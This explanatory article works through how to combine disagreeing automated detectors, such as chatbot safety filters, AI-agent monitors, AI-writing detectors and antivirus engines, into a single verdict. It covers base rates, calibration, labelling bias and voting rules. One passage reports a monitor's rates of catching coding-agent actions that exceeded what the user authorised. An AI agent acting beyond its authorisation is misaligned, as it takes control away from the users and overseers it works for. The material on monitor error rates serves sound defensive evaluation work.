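# Combining disagreeing automated detectors into one verdict for non-experts

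## Detectors, their errors and why they disagree

A detector is an automated classifier that checks an item, such as a chat message, a file or a video, for a given property, such as misuse, malware or fakery. Every detector makes mistakes, so many organisations run several on the same item. The detectors whose outputs an organisation combines form a panel. Their outputs often conflict, and someone must act despite the conflict.

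A user asks a company's public chatbot how to read other people's traffic on a shared office network. Three filters examine the message, and two flag it as misuse while one clears it. A manager who has no training in statistics and does not know how the filters work must decide whether to suspend the account. The user could be an intruder, a technician, or a student revising for a network security exam. The manager needs a verdict, meaning a single statement about the message to act on.

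### From score to flag

Most detectors use a model to give the item a numerical score that rises with the evidence for the property. The detector then returns a flag ("yes") if the score is above a threshold and a clear ("no") if it is below.

Different tools share this design. Jailbreak filters screen the text going into or out of a chatbot for attempts to get round the model's safety rules. Agent monitors check what an AI agent does, such as each command a coding assistant is about to run. Antivirus engines examine files for malicious code. Deepfake checkers examine images, sound or video for signs of synthesis or editing.

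A detector's score often looks like a probability without being one. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" for a student's essay. The instructor cannot tell from the percent sign whether the figure is the probability that a machine wrote the essay, the essay's percentile within some reference collection, or the share of its sentences that resemble machine prose.

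A lower threshold catches more bad items but also flags more harmless ones. For some properties, no threshold keeps both kinds of error acceptably low. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested AI models on tweets in several languages and found no threshold at which most flags were right and the models also caught most of the hate. Many of the false flags were on tweets that were crude or aggressive but attacked no protected group, which made up 38%, on average, of the top 0.5% of tweets by score.

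### What one flag is worth

Sensitivity is the share of truly bad items that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it clears, and one minus the specificity is the false-positive rate. These rates describe how a detector behaves on items already known to be bad or harmless, but the manager sees only the flag and doesn't know which kind of item it is. To work out how likely a flagged item is to be bad, the manager also needs the base rate, which is the share of all examined items that are truly bad.

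A reference example with round numbers shows how much the base rate matters. The company's filters examine 10,000 messages, of which 100 are misuse, a base rate of 1%. Each of the three filters has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. One filter on its own then produces these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

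The filter raises 585 flags and 90 of them are right, so a flagged message is misuse only about 15% of the time. Harmless messages outnumber misuse by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces far more flags than catching 90% of the misuse. Schnell does a similar calculation for a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI-generated essays and 95% of human-written ones. Its flags are right about 16% of the time when 1% of the essays are AI-generated, and 95% of the time when half are.

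The calculation is shorter in odds, and odds also make it easier to bring in a second or third detector. The odds that an item is bad are the probability that it is bad divided by the probability that it is harmless, so a base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more often that result occurs on bad items than on harmless ones. For the filter in the example:

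- likelihood ratio of a flag = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18
- likelihood ratio of a clear = 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105

Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes a probability, then takes one line:

**odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio**

A flag turns odds of misuse of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99, or 2 to 11. That is a probability of 2 in 13, or about 15%, which matches the count. A clear turns 1 to 99 into 0.105 to 99, so roughly one cleared message in 940 is misuse.

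The odds form also shows that, at this base rate, a flag is right more often than wrong only if the likelihood ratio is above 99. With 90% sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to below about 0.9%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about intrusion detection software, which watches a network for break-ins. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still lacked a clear understanding of what a "low" false-alarm rate is.

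A detector's flags can be much stronger evidence than its clears. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Those rates imply a likelihood ratio of about 200 for a block and 0.17 for a pass. Compared with the filter in the example, a block is far better evidence of trouble and a pass is somewhat weaker evidence of safety, although 52 cases is a small sample for estimating sensitivity. The people such a monitor replaces can miss far more. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor showed a dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers during a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the monitor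 stopped 89%.

### Why detectors disagree

Several things can split a panel, and more than one may be at work on the same message.

Filters may disagree because they have different targets. Google's ShieldGemma covers four policies: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. Meta's Llama Guard began with six categories of harm and later moved to 13, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). One of NVIDIA's filters uses 23 categories, including profanity and unauthorised advice (full list in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*). If a harmless message contains a swear word, NVIDIA's filter can be correct to flag it and Google's can be correct to clear it.

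In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 346 harmful questions to five language models, with and without supporting documents, and ran three filters over the same answers. One of the filters, WildGuard, comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The table gives the percentage of answers each filter flagged as unsafe.

| Topic of the question | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
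|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| Hate speech | 15.5 | 16.5 | 25.0 |
| All topics | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

The filters have similar overall rates, shown in the bottom row, but their rates differ by category. ShieldGemma's rate for fraud is probably so low because none of its four policies names fraud. The researchers also measured agreement between filters with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. LlamaGuard and WildGuard reached 0.66, while the two pairs that include ShieldGemma reached 0.47 and 0.48. If the filter that cleared the network question rarely flags cyberattacks of any kind, its verdict gives the manager only very weak evidence that the question is harmless.

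Filters can use the same label for different things. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven moderation systems the same 1.3 million synthetic sentences. Mistral's moderation service gave hate scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.03. Mistral's service seems to react to the group a sentence names, and OpenAI's to what the sentence says about the group.

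Detectors also disagree because of their training data, since each works best on material like what it learned from. Partnership on AI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* describes a 2020 contest for deepfake detectors in which the winning models caught a little over 82% of fakes that resembled their training videos and around 65% of fakes in an unfamiliar set. Detectors can disagree widely on unfamiliar material. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers, all written by people. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays and at least one flagged 89, so the detectors disagreed on 71. Several early detectors relied on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to choose predictable wording. Another team later built detectors specifically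 for essays from one graduate admissions exam, reported that they separated human from AI writing almost perfectly, and found no disadvantage for non-native speakers.

Detectors can also disagree when their scores match, because their thresholds differ. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the outputs that Mistral's service flags a sentence above a score of 0.629 and OpenAI's above roughly 0.40. If both gave a sentence 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it. Some detectors also offer an in-between label, and the user has to decide whether it counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested this on essays from before the release of ChatGPT. With one detector, GPTZero, accepting less confident results and counting "mixed" labels as AI use raised the false-positive rate about tenfold.

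Detectors can also disagree by chance, because training a model starts from random numbers and a different start gives a slightly different detector. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity detectors repeatedly with different random seeds. The versions were about equally accurate on average, yet the decision on roughly 30% of the texts could change with the seed. Some of these conflicts arose on texts where all the human annotators had agreed, so disagreement between detectors doesn't prove that an item is hard to judge.

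Many items are hard to judge, though. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter with a separate "controversial" label for items whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. To find such items, the team trained strict and loose versions of a model and looked for items on which they disagreed. Other items are harmless but resemble harmful ones. *Clio* (2024), a study of how people use Anthropic's Claude models, found groups of harmless conversations that safety classifiers had flagged, including requests for résumé advice, questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and programming questions close to security or networking. The message on the manager's desk could easily be of the last kind.

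### What more data can settle

More data helps most when a detector's errors come from its training. If a detector fails on essays by second-language writers, its developers can add such essays to the training data and test again. Developers can also reduce errors caused by chance by training several versions of the detector and taking a majority vote.

However, extra training data can reduce a detector's error only to a certain limit. Schnell derives this limit for texts that are equally likely to come from a human or a machine. The lowest average error that any detector can reach is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are, from 0 when their distributions are identical to 1 when no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.8, for example, the best possible detector still errs on 10% of texts. The limit can fall only if the detector receives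 more information about the item, such as a longer text. In the manager's case, the rest of the conversation might well show whether the user is a technician or an intruder.

Other disputes are about what the detectors should flag. The company must decide, for example, whether a stranger's question about network traffic counts as misuse. Collecting more labelled messages will not settle this, because whoever labels them must already have taken a position. Setting a threshold also depends partly on the company's judgment. Measurement can show how many extra false flags come with each extra catch, but the company has to decide how many it will accept. Artificial Analysis compared guardrail models, the industry's name for these filters, on 7,232 prompts from three public test sets and concluded that no single one is best. The operator of a clinical tool may accept many false flags to avoid one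 miss, while a social platform may accept more misses to avoid false flags.

Filter rankings on common test sets partly measure how well each filter's policy matches that of the people who labelled the test. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* scores filters by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, on a scale up to 100. On Aegis, a test set with strict labels, WildGuard scored 89.4 and a version of ShieldGemma 70.3. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, WildGuard scored 72.1 and ShieldGemma 82.1. Policy alone also changed the scores of the largest Qwen filter. When the testers counted its "controversial" label as unsafe, it scored 91.4 on Aegis and 68.8 on OpenAI's set, and when they counted the label as safe, the same model scored 76.0 and 81.3.

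The company with the split panel has two separate jobs. It must estimate how likely the message is to be misuse under the company's own definition, given how often each filter errs and whether the filters tend to err on the same messages. It must also tell the manager what the evidence shows in terms that a person without statistical training will read correctly. Partnership on AI had already asked what users without such training should do when several models conflict. A correct estimate does not ensure that the manager will understand the evidence. In the reference example, each filter is right on about 95% of all messages, but a manager who suspends the account after hearing only that a "95% accurate" filter flagged the message will be wrong about 85% of the time.

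## Measuring and calibrating each detector

Before the company combines its three filters, it needs to know how reliable each one's output is. For flags and clears, it measures sensitivity and specificity. For scores, it checks calibration. If a filter is well calibrated, about 30% of the messages it scores at 30% are misuse. Both checks need labelled items, whose true category someone has established, and these are often hard to get.

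### What a percentage score means

A score of 0.8 can stand for different things in different detectors. Many chat filters are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe". The model computes a number z for each answer, and a formula called the softmax turns the two numbers into shares that add up to 1:

**score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))**

One detector may calculate its score with a formula. Nothing in the formula makes the score match how often messages with that score are misuse, although people often call it a probability. Another may be a general chatbot asked to state its confidence, so "80%" is part of the text it generates. A third may report the share of a text that it labelled as machine-written.

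Readers can easily misread the percentages that AI-writing detectors report. Turnitin, whose software checks student work, changed its English detector in October 2026. The new model scores each sentence from 0 to 1 and labels it as AI if the score is above a threshold. The teacher sees the percentage of evaluated sentences with that label. A result of 80% means that four in five of those sentences crossed the threshold, not that there is an 80% chance that the student used AI. The software leaves out lists, headings, tables and references, so the figure may not be a share of the whole essay.

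GPTZero puts the whole text into one of three classes (AI, Mixed or Human), and its percentage is the model's confidence in that class. Suppose a student wrote seven paragraphs of an essay and a chatbot wrote three of the same length. If both detectors worked perfectly, Turnitin would show about 30% and GPTZero would show "Mixed" with confidence near 100%. Their average, 65%, would describe nothing about the essay.

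GPTZero and Turnitin both publish some error rates. GPTZero's label "highly confident" corresponds to an error rate below 2%, "moderately confident" to about 10%, and "uncertain" to 14% or more. Turnitin aims to flag fewer than 1% of fully human documents, counting only results above 20% as flags. Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report* explains that false positives are more common below 20%, so the software shows an asterisk instead of any score from 1% to 19%. Keeping false positives low means missing more AI text, and Turnitin says a document marked 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing. The probability that a particular student cheated also depends on how many students cheat, so these figures alone can't provide it. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* tells teachers to treat the score as one data point among several.

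### Calibration step by step

To calibrate a filter, the company first collects labelled messages that the filter's developers did not use in training. It then sorts the messages into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of messages that were really misuse. Here is an invented result for 1,000 messages:

| Score range | Messages | Average score | Misuse | Share misuse | Gap |
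|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 700 | 0.04 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 100 | 0.40 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 80 | 0.65 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 120 | 0.95 | 78 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its share of misuse on the vertical axis. A calibrated filter's points lie on the diagonal. This filter's points all lie below the diagonal because its scores are too high.

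Expected calibration error (ECE) sums up the diagram in one number. It is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of items in it:

**ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share bad − average score|**

In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.107, or 10.7%. Studies of filters often bin by the filter's confidence in whichever answer it gave and compare that confidence with the share of correct answers, but the arithmetic is the same.

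A filter can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 1% of messages are misuse and a filter gives every message a score of 0.01, its ECE is zero, but its scores do not separate misuse from other messages. Because ECE is an average, it also hides where the gaps are. In the example, the 700 low-scoring messages pull the average down, while scores above 0.5, which the company is most likely to act on, are too high by 0.3 or more.

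Two other measures are calculated for each item separately and then averaged. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the filter's score and the true label, which is 1 for a bad item and 0 for a harmless one. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the filter gave to the correct answer. Log loss is much higher for confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.92, and one given with 99.9% confidence has a loss of 6.9.

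Three common methods correct the scores without retraining the filter. The first two work on the log odds, ln(score / (1 − score)).

**Temperature scaling** divides the log odds of each score by a single number T, which the company chooses to minimise log loss on the labelled messages. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, so with T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The method cannot move a score across 0.5, so it cannot correct the filter in the table, where messages scored around 0.65 are misuse only a quarter of the time.

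**Platt scaling** multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. Multiplying by 0.7 and subtracting 1.5 turns the four average scores in the table into 0.02, 0.14, 0.26 and 0.64, all within about 0.01 of the observed shares.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It replaces scores with the observed shares of misuse and merges neighbouring groups whose shares are in the wrong order. If the third bin had contained 8 cases of misuse in 80 messages (10%), below the second bin's 15%, the method would have pooled the two and given both a probability of 13% (23 in 180). It can fit any rising curve, but it needs more labels than the other two methods and can fit chance variation as if it were a real pattern.

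Whichever method the company uses, it should measure the result on labelled messages that it did not use for the correction. Developers can also train a filter to produce calibrated estimates from the start. *ProbGuard* (2026) does this for a filter that reads only the first few words of a chatbot's reply and estimates the risk that the full reply will be unsafe.

### Adjusting for a different base rate

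A calibrated probability is correct only for the base rate of the messages used to calibrate it. The invented test set contains 127 cases of misuse in 1,000 messages, perhaps because the company added known cases to have enough to study. On the real service, only 1% of messages are misuse. The adjustment again uses odds:

**new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)**

A message with a corrected score of 0.64 has odds of 0.64 to 0.36, or about 1.78. The base-rate odds fall from 127/873 to 1/99, so the new odds are about 0.12, a probability of 11%. A manager who saw "64%" would greatly overestimate the risk, even though the company had calibrated the filter correctly on its test set.

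The adjustment assumes that only the proportion of misuse differs. If the kinds of misuse or harmless messages also differ, the company needs new labels.

### How well calibrated current filters are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine filters on 12 public test sets. It left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't easily be read as probabilities. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for users' messages (WildGuard) and 11.4% for chatbots' replies (MD-Judge). Most filters were overconfident, with most of their answers at 90% to 100% confidence. Results also varied widely by test set. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9% on one and 68% on another.

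Calibration was especially poor for messages written as jailbreaks. WildGuard classified these well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. A filter can therefore be good at sorting messages while its scores are a poor guide to how far to trust each answer. A single word could also change some scores sharply. Llama Guard gave a blank message a 75.5% probability of being safe, but gave a message containing only the word "unsafe" 18.2%.

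Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores. They fitted temperature scaling on one test set and applied it to the others, which lowered Llama Guard's average ECE on replies from 22.7% to 19.4%. They also tried a method that needs no labels, which records a filter's scores for a blank input and uses them to cancel its built-in bias towards one answer. This helped most of the filters on users' messages but raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. No method fixed the problem for every filter.

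The problem persists in newer filters. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 filters, including one of their own, on seven test sets. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 8.8% to 25.8%. Qwen3Guard was among the best at ranking messages by risk, but it had a high rate of overconfident errors, which are wrong answers given with more than 90% confidence.

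ECE alone can be misleading. In the study, Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but their log losses were 1.69 and 0.50. Llama Guard 4's log loss was worse than the 0.69 a filter would get by giving every message a score of 0.5. Since it still classified most messages correctly, it must have made some of its mistakes with extreme confidence. If the company multiplied such a filter's stated odds into a combined estimate, one of those mistakes could outweigh two correct filters.

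Detectors can also be poorly calibrated on harmless messages that look dangerous. WildGuard's ECE was 2% on one set of chatbot replies but 24% on harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a mosquito.

Lek and colleagues' own filter had the best calibration in the comparison. Most filters read a message and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". Theirs hides parts of the message and measures how well a language model can fill them in, first on the assumption that the message is safe and then that it is unsafe. The difference between the two results estimates the log of the likelihood ratio. The filter converts this to a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe messages are equally common, so its output needs the base-rate adjustment. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is unsafe under that assumption, but if only 1% of messages are unsafe, the odds become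 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. The method also needs more computation than predicting a single word.

A filter's flags and clears may need separate calibration curves. A wrong flag blocks something harmless, while a wrong clear misses something bad. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) proves that one curve cannot fit both when flags and clears with the same raw score are right at different rates. Suppose that, at a given score, 95% of clears and 70% of flags are right, and nine in ten items with that score are clears. The best single curve gives 92.5% for all of them, which is 2.5 points too low for the clears and 22.5 points too high for the flags.

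In their experiments, though, separate calibration curves were not what helped most. Sandoval and Topcu trained small statistical models, called probes, to read a filter's internal state and estimate whether its answer was wrong under a given policy. They then reversed the answers that were probably wrong. For a filter called Beaver on one of the two datasets, agreement with the policy changed as follows:

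| Setup | Agreement with the policy |
|---|---|
| Filter alone | 78.7% |
| One probe, one calibration curve | 86.7% |
| One probe, separate curves for flags and clears | 88.9% |
| Separate probes, one curve | 92.0% |
| Separate probes, separate curves | 92.0% |

Once flags and clears had their own probes, separate curves added almost nothing in any of the six combinations of filter and dataset. In these tests, the labels came from an AI judge applying the policy. When people's labels were used instead, agreement rose in four of the six combinations and fell in two. The method also needs access to the filter's internals, which a company doesn't have if it rents the filter as an online service. Probes that used only the filter's score caught far fewer of the cases the filter had missed, because it had given many of them confident "safe" scores.

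### Getting labels when people check only the flags

All of these methods depend on labels, but reviewers usually label the messages a filter flagged and rarely the ones it cleared, so the filter's misses stay hidden. In the reference example, reviewers would check one filter's 585 flagged messages and confirm 90 cases of misuse. The 10 cases it missed are among the 9,415 cleared messages that nobody reads. In the company's records, the filter would appear to have caught every case, for a sensitivity of 100%.

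Medical researchers call this verification bias. Patients with a positive screening test get a biopsy, but most with a negative test don't, so a study that counts only biopsied patients overstates the test's sensitivity. It also understates the test's specificity, because it leaves out most of the healthy people the test correctly cleared.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the clears as well and scale the result up. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Suppose the filter produces F flags and C clears, and checks show that a share f of the flags and a share c of the clears are bad. Then:

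**sensitivity = F × f / (F × f + C × c)**

**specificity = C × (1 − c) / (C × (1 − c) + F × (1 − f))**

The correction works only if reviewers choose messages at random within each group, or for reasons the calculation accounts for. If they read only the cleared messages that drew complaints, c will be too high and the estimated sensitivity too low.

The sample of clears has to be large. If reviewers check 500 of the 9,415, they will find about 0.5 missed messages on average. There is a 58% chance that they will find none, and the company will again estimate a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 90%. If they find one, it stands for about 19 missed messages and the estimate drops to 83%. If they find two, it drops to 70%. When 500 checks find nothing, the usual 95% upper limit on the share of clears that are missed messages is 3 in 500, which would allow for 56 missed messages and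 a sensitivity of only 61%.

Reviewers can find more misses by checking more of the messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 8 of the 10 misses are among the 915 highest-scoring cleared messages. Checking 400 of those and 100 of the other 8,500 would find 3.5 misses on average, instead of 0.5 from a random sample of 500. The company could then scale up the count from each group separately to estimate the total. It should still check some low-scoring messages, since Sandoval and Topcu found that many misses had confident "safe" scores.

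Specificity is usually easier to measure, because most messages are harmless and some harmless items can be identified without reviewers. For example, Turnitin tests each update on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT existed, so it can be confident that people wrote them. It cannot use these papers to measure how much AI writing the detector misses, and they may differ from what students write now.

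People who label items also make mistakes. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently look for defects in 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes food orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged. Most of their disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed. If reviewers miss some of the misuse that the filter also misses, the filter's measured sensitivity will be too high.

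### Estimating the base rate from the flags

The company can estimate how much misuse there is without labelling every message, provided it knows the filter's error rates. Its flags include the misuse that the filter catches and the harmless messages that it wrongly flags:

**flag rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)**

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen solved this equation for the base rate in 1978:

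**base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the reference example, the filter flags 585 of 10,000 messages, or 5.85%. The estimate is (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1%, which is the true rate. The raw flag rate is almost six times as high.

When misuse is rare, the estimated base rate depends heavily on the measured specificity. If the company measured a specificity of 96% instead of the true 95%, it would estimate a base rate of 2.2% instead of 1%. If it measured 94%, the estimate would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Measuring 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only from 1% to 1.1%. The company should therefore spend most of its labelling effort on harmless messages. It would need about 7,300 of them to measure a 5% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point. *How to Correctly Report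 LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing labels between the two kinds of item to minimize the final margin of error.

Researchers now use the formula to correct AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a judge that flagged similar pairs among 65,704 drawn from peer reviews. On labelled pairs, the judge flagged 61 of 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and correctly left 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs unflagged (its specificity). When the judge's flag rate was below its false-positive rate of 3.2%, the paper set the estimated share of similar pairs to zero. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the specificity has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the paper's confidence intervals include this uncertainty.

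The formula also fails if a detector hardly responds to the problem. The food-ordering agent studied by Zhang and colleagues had an automatic check that passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while a human reviewer found 23 defects. With a flag rate of zero, the formula gives zero or less whatever the true rate is. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A separate AI judge graded the quality of the conversations and, in a set of 220, wrote notes about possible bugs in 125, but the check didn't use its notes or grades. A company should therefore measure the output it acts on, even if another part of the system detects the problems.

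Another way is to label a random sample and use the filter's flags only to refine the estimate. Suppose the company labels 1,000 random messages and finds 12 cases of misuse, and the filter flags 6.2% of the sample but only 5.85% of all messages. The sample probably contains slightly too much misuse, so the company would lower its estimate from 1.2% to about 1.15%. In simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), an estimator of this type stayed more reliable than the Rogan-Gladen formula when the judge was poor.

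### Why the measurements go out of date

A filter's sensitivity is an average over many kinds of misuse, so it changes with the mix. Suppose a filter catches 95% of blatant misuse and 60% of disguised misuse. On a test set where 90% of the misuse is blatant, its sensitivity is 91.5%. If half of the misuse in deployment is disguised, its sensitivity there is 77.5%, although the filter hasn't changed. Specificity and calibration also change with the mix of cases.

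Fiedler measured how much error rates can differ between sources. An AI judge graded two language models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, on a scale where a perfect judge gets 1 and a useless one gets 0. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by this number, so a small value magnifies any error in the measurements. In one case, correcting both models' grades with the error rates from one model's answers led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

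Inputs also change after a detector is in use. A company may not notice the change from its flag rate, because new misuse that the filter misses is counted as ordinary traffic. Sandoval and Topcu tested an alarm that monitors the probes' estimates of how often the filter is wrong and needs no new labels. They added a type of harm absent from the probes' training data and slowly raised its share of the traffic to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new harm reached 11.5% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no new harm. In the company's case, all misuse is only 1% of messages, so a new kind could spread for a long time before such an alarm went off.

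After each alarm, the researchers labelled new items in batches of 300 and retrained the probes. In 79 of 100 cases, four or fewer batches brought performance to within five points of its earlier level. In the other 21, the next step would have been to retrain the filter. The researchers created these changes artificially, and real ones may be harder to detect and repair.

Detectors also change over time. An earlier version of Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection Capabilities* describes a percentage based on the average scores of overlapping segments, whereas the current version describes one based on the number of sentences that score above a threshold. When GPTZero added its "mixed" class in January 2024, the AI probability of some texts fell because part of it moved to the new class. Antivirus engines can also change their labels for an unchanged file. Turnitin does not update old results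 unless someone resubmits the document, so two essays in the same folder may have percentages from different versions of its detector. The company should store the filter's version with every score and repeat the calibration when the version changes. Statisticians can also estimate error rates without labeled examples, from how often several detectors agree, but only under strong assumptions.

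## Any, all, majority and staged rules for yes-or-no results

Once the company knows how often each filter errs, the simplest way to reach one verdict is to count flags. The company picks a number k and treats a message as misuse if at least k of its n filters flag it. Under the "any" rule, k is 1, so a single flag is enough. Under the "all" rule, k equals n, so every filter must flag the message. A majority rule requires flags from more than half of the filters.

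Doctors who combine medical tests use the same rules under other names. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives "believe the positive" as another name for "any" and "believe the negative" for "all". In the manager's case, two of three filters flagged the question about network traffic. The "any" and majority rules would both classify it as misuse, but "all" would not, so the verdict the manager receives depends on which rule the company chose.

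### Error rates of the combined verdict

Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the error rates of each rule from those of the individual tests. They assume conditional independence, meaning that among items of the same true kind, one detector's result says nothing about another's. For two detectors with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and specificities c₁ and c₂:

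- **"all":** sensitivity = s₁ × s₂, specificity = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)
- **"any":** sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂), specificity = c₁ × c₂

Under "all", both filters have to catch a bad message, so their sensitivities multiply. Both also have to flag a harmless message before it gets a "misuse" verdict, so their false-positive rates multiply too. Under "any", the miss rates and the specificities multiply. Each rule therefore improves either sensitivity or specificity at the expense of the other. Two of the company's filters, each with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would reach 81% sensitivity and 99.75% specificity under "all", and 99% sensitivity and 90.25% specificity under "any".

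With three detectors, a majority needs two flags:

**majority sensitivity = s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ − 2s₁s₂s₃**

The first three terms cover the three possible pairs. Together they count a message flagged by all three filters three times, so the last term subtracts two of those counts. For the company's filters, this gives a sensitivity of 3 × 0.81 − 2 × 0.729 = 97.2%. The same formula with specificities in place of sensitivities gives a specificity of 99.3%. A majority of three therefore beats a single filter on both measures.

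For any k and n, if all the detectors have the same sensitivity s, the sensitivity of the combined verdict is the chance of at least k flags on a bad item:

**Σ C(n, j) × s^j × (1 − s)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n**

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j detectors out of n. Replacing s with the false-positive rate gives the false-positive rate of the combined verdict.

The table applies the rules to the reference example of 10,000 messages, 100 of them misuse.

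| Rule for a "misuse" verdict | Misuse caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | "Misuse" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter on its own | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Any of three | 99.9 | 1,412 | 7% |
| Majority of three | 97.2 | 72 | 58% |
| All three | 72.9 | 1 | 98% |

The "any" rule misses almost no misuse, but about 14 of every 15 users it flags did nothing wrong. The "all" rule hardly ever flags a harmless user, but it misses 27 cases of misuse. These figures assume the filters make errors independently. If the filters all raised their false alarms on the same messages, the "all" rule would produce 495 false alarms instead of one.

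The better rule also depends on the base rate. Böttcher and colleagues show that when the condition is rare, most errors are false positives, which favours "all", and when it is common, most are misses, which favours "any". If half of the 10,000 messages were misuse, 87% of the "misuse" verdicts from "any" would be correct, while "all" would miss 1,355 cases.

Some single models contain an "any" rule. GLiGuard, a small filter for chatbots (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), classifies a message in several ways: whether it is safe, which of 14 kinds of harm it involves and which of 11 jailbreak strategies it uses. In the original design, detecting a harm or a jailbreak strategy was enough to make the verdict "unsafe", even if the safety judgment was "safe". After testing the parts separately, the developers left the jailbreak judgment out of the verdict because safety and harm alone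 gave the best average F1. Adding a judgment to an "any" rule can only add flags, so the jailbreak judgment presumably added too many false ones.

### What a majority verdict hides

A majority verdict puts messages with two flags and messages with three flags in the same group. Counting the messages in the reference example by number of flags shows how different they are:

| Flags | Misuse | Harmless | Probability of misuse |
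|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9 | 1.2 | 98% |
| 2 | 24.3 | 70.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1,340 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 8,488 | 0.001% |

The 58% in the earlier table is an average over the top two rows and does not match either one. The odds form gives the same result for a split message. Two flags and one clear have a combined likelihood ratio of 18 × 18 × 0.105, or about 34, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 34 to 99, a probability of 26%.

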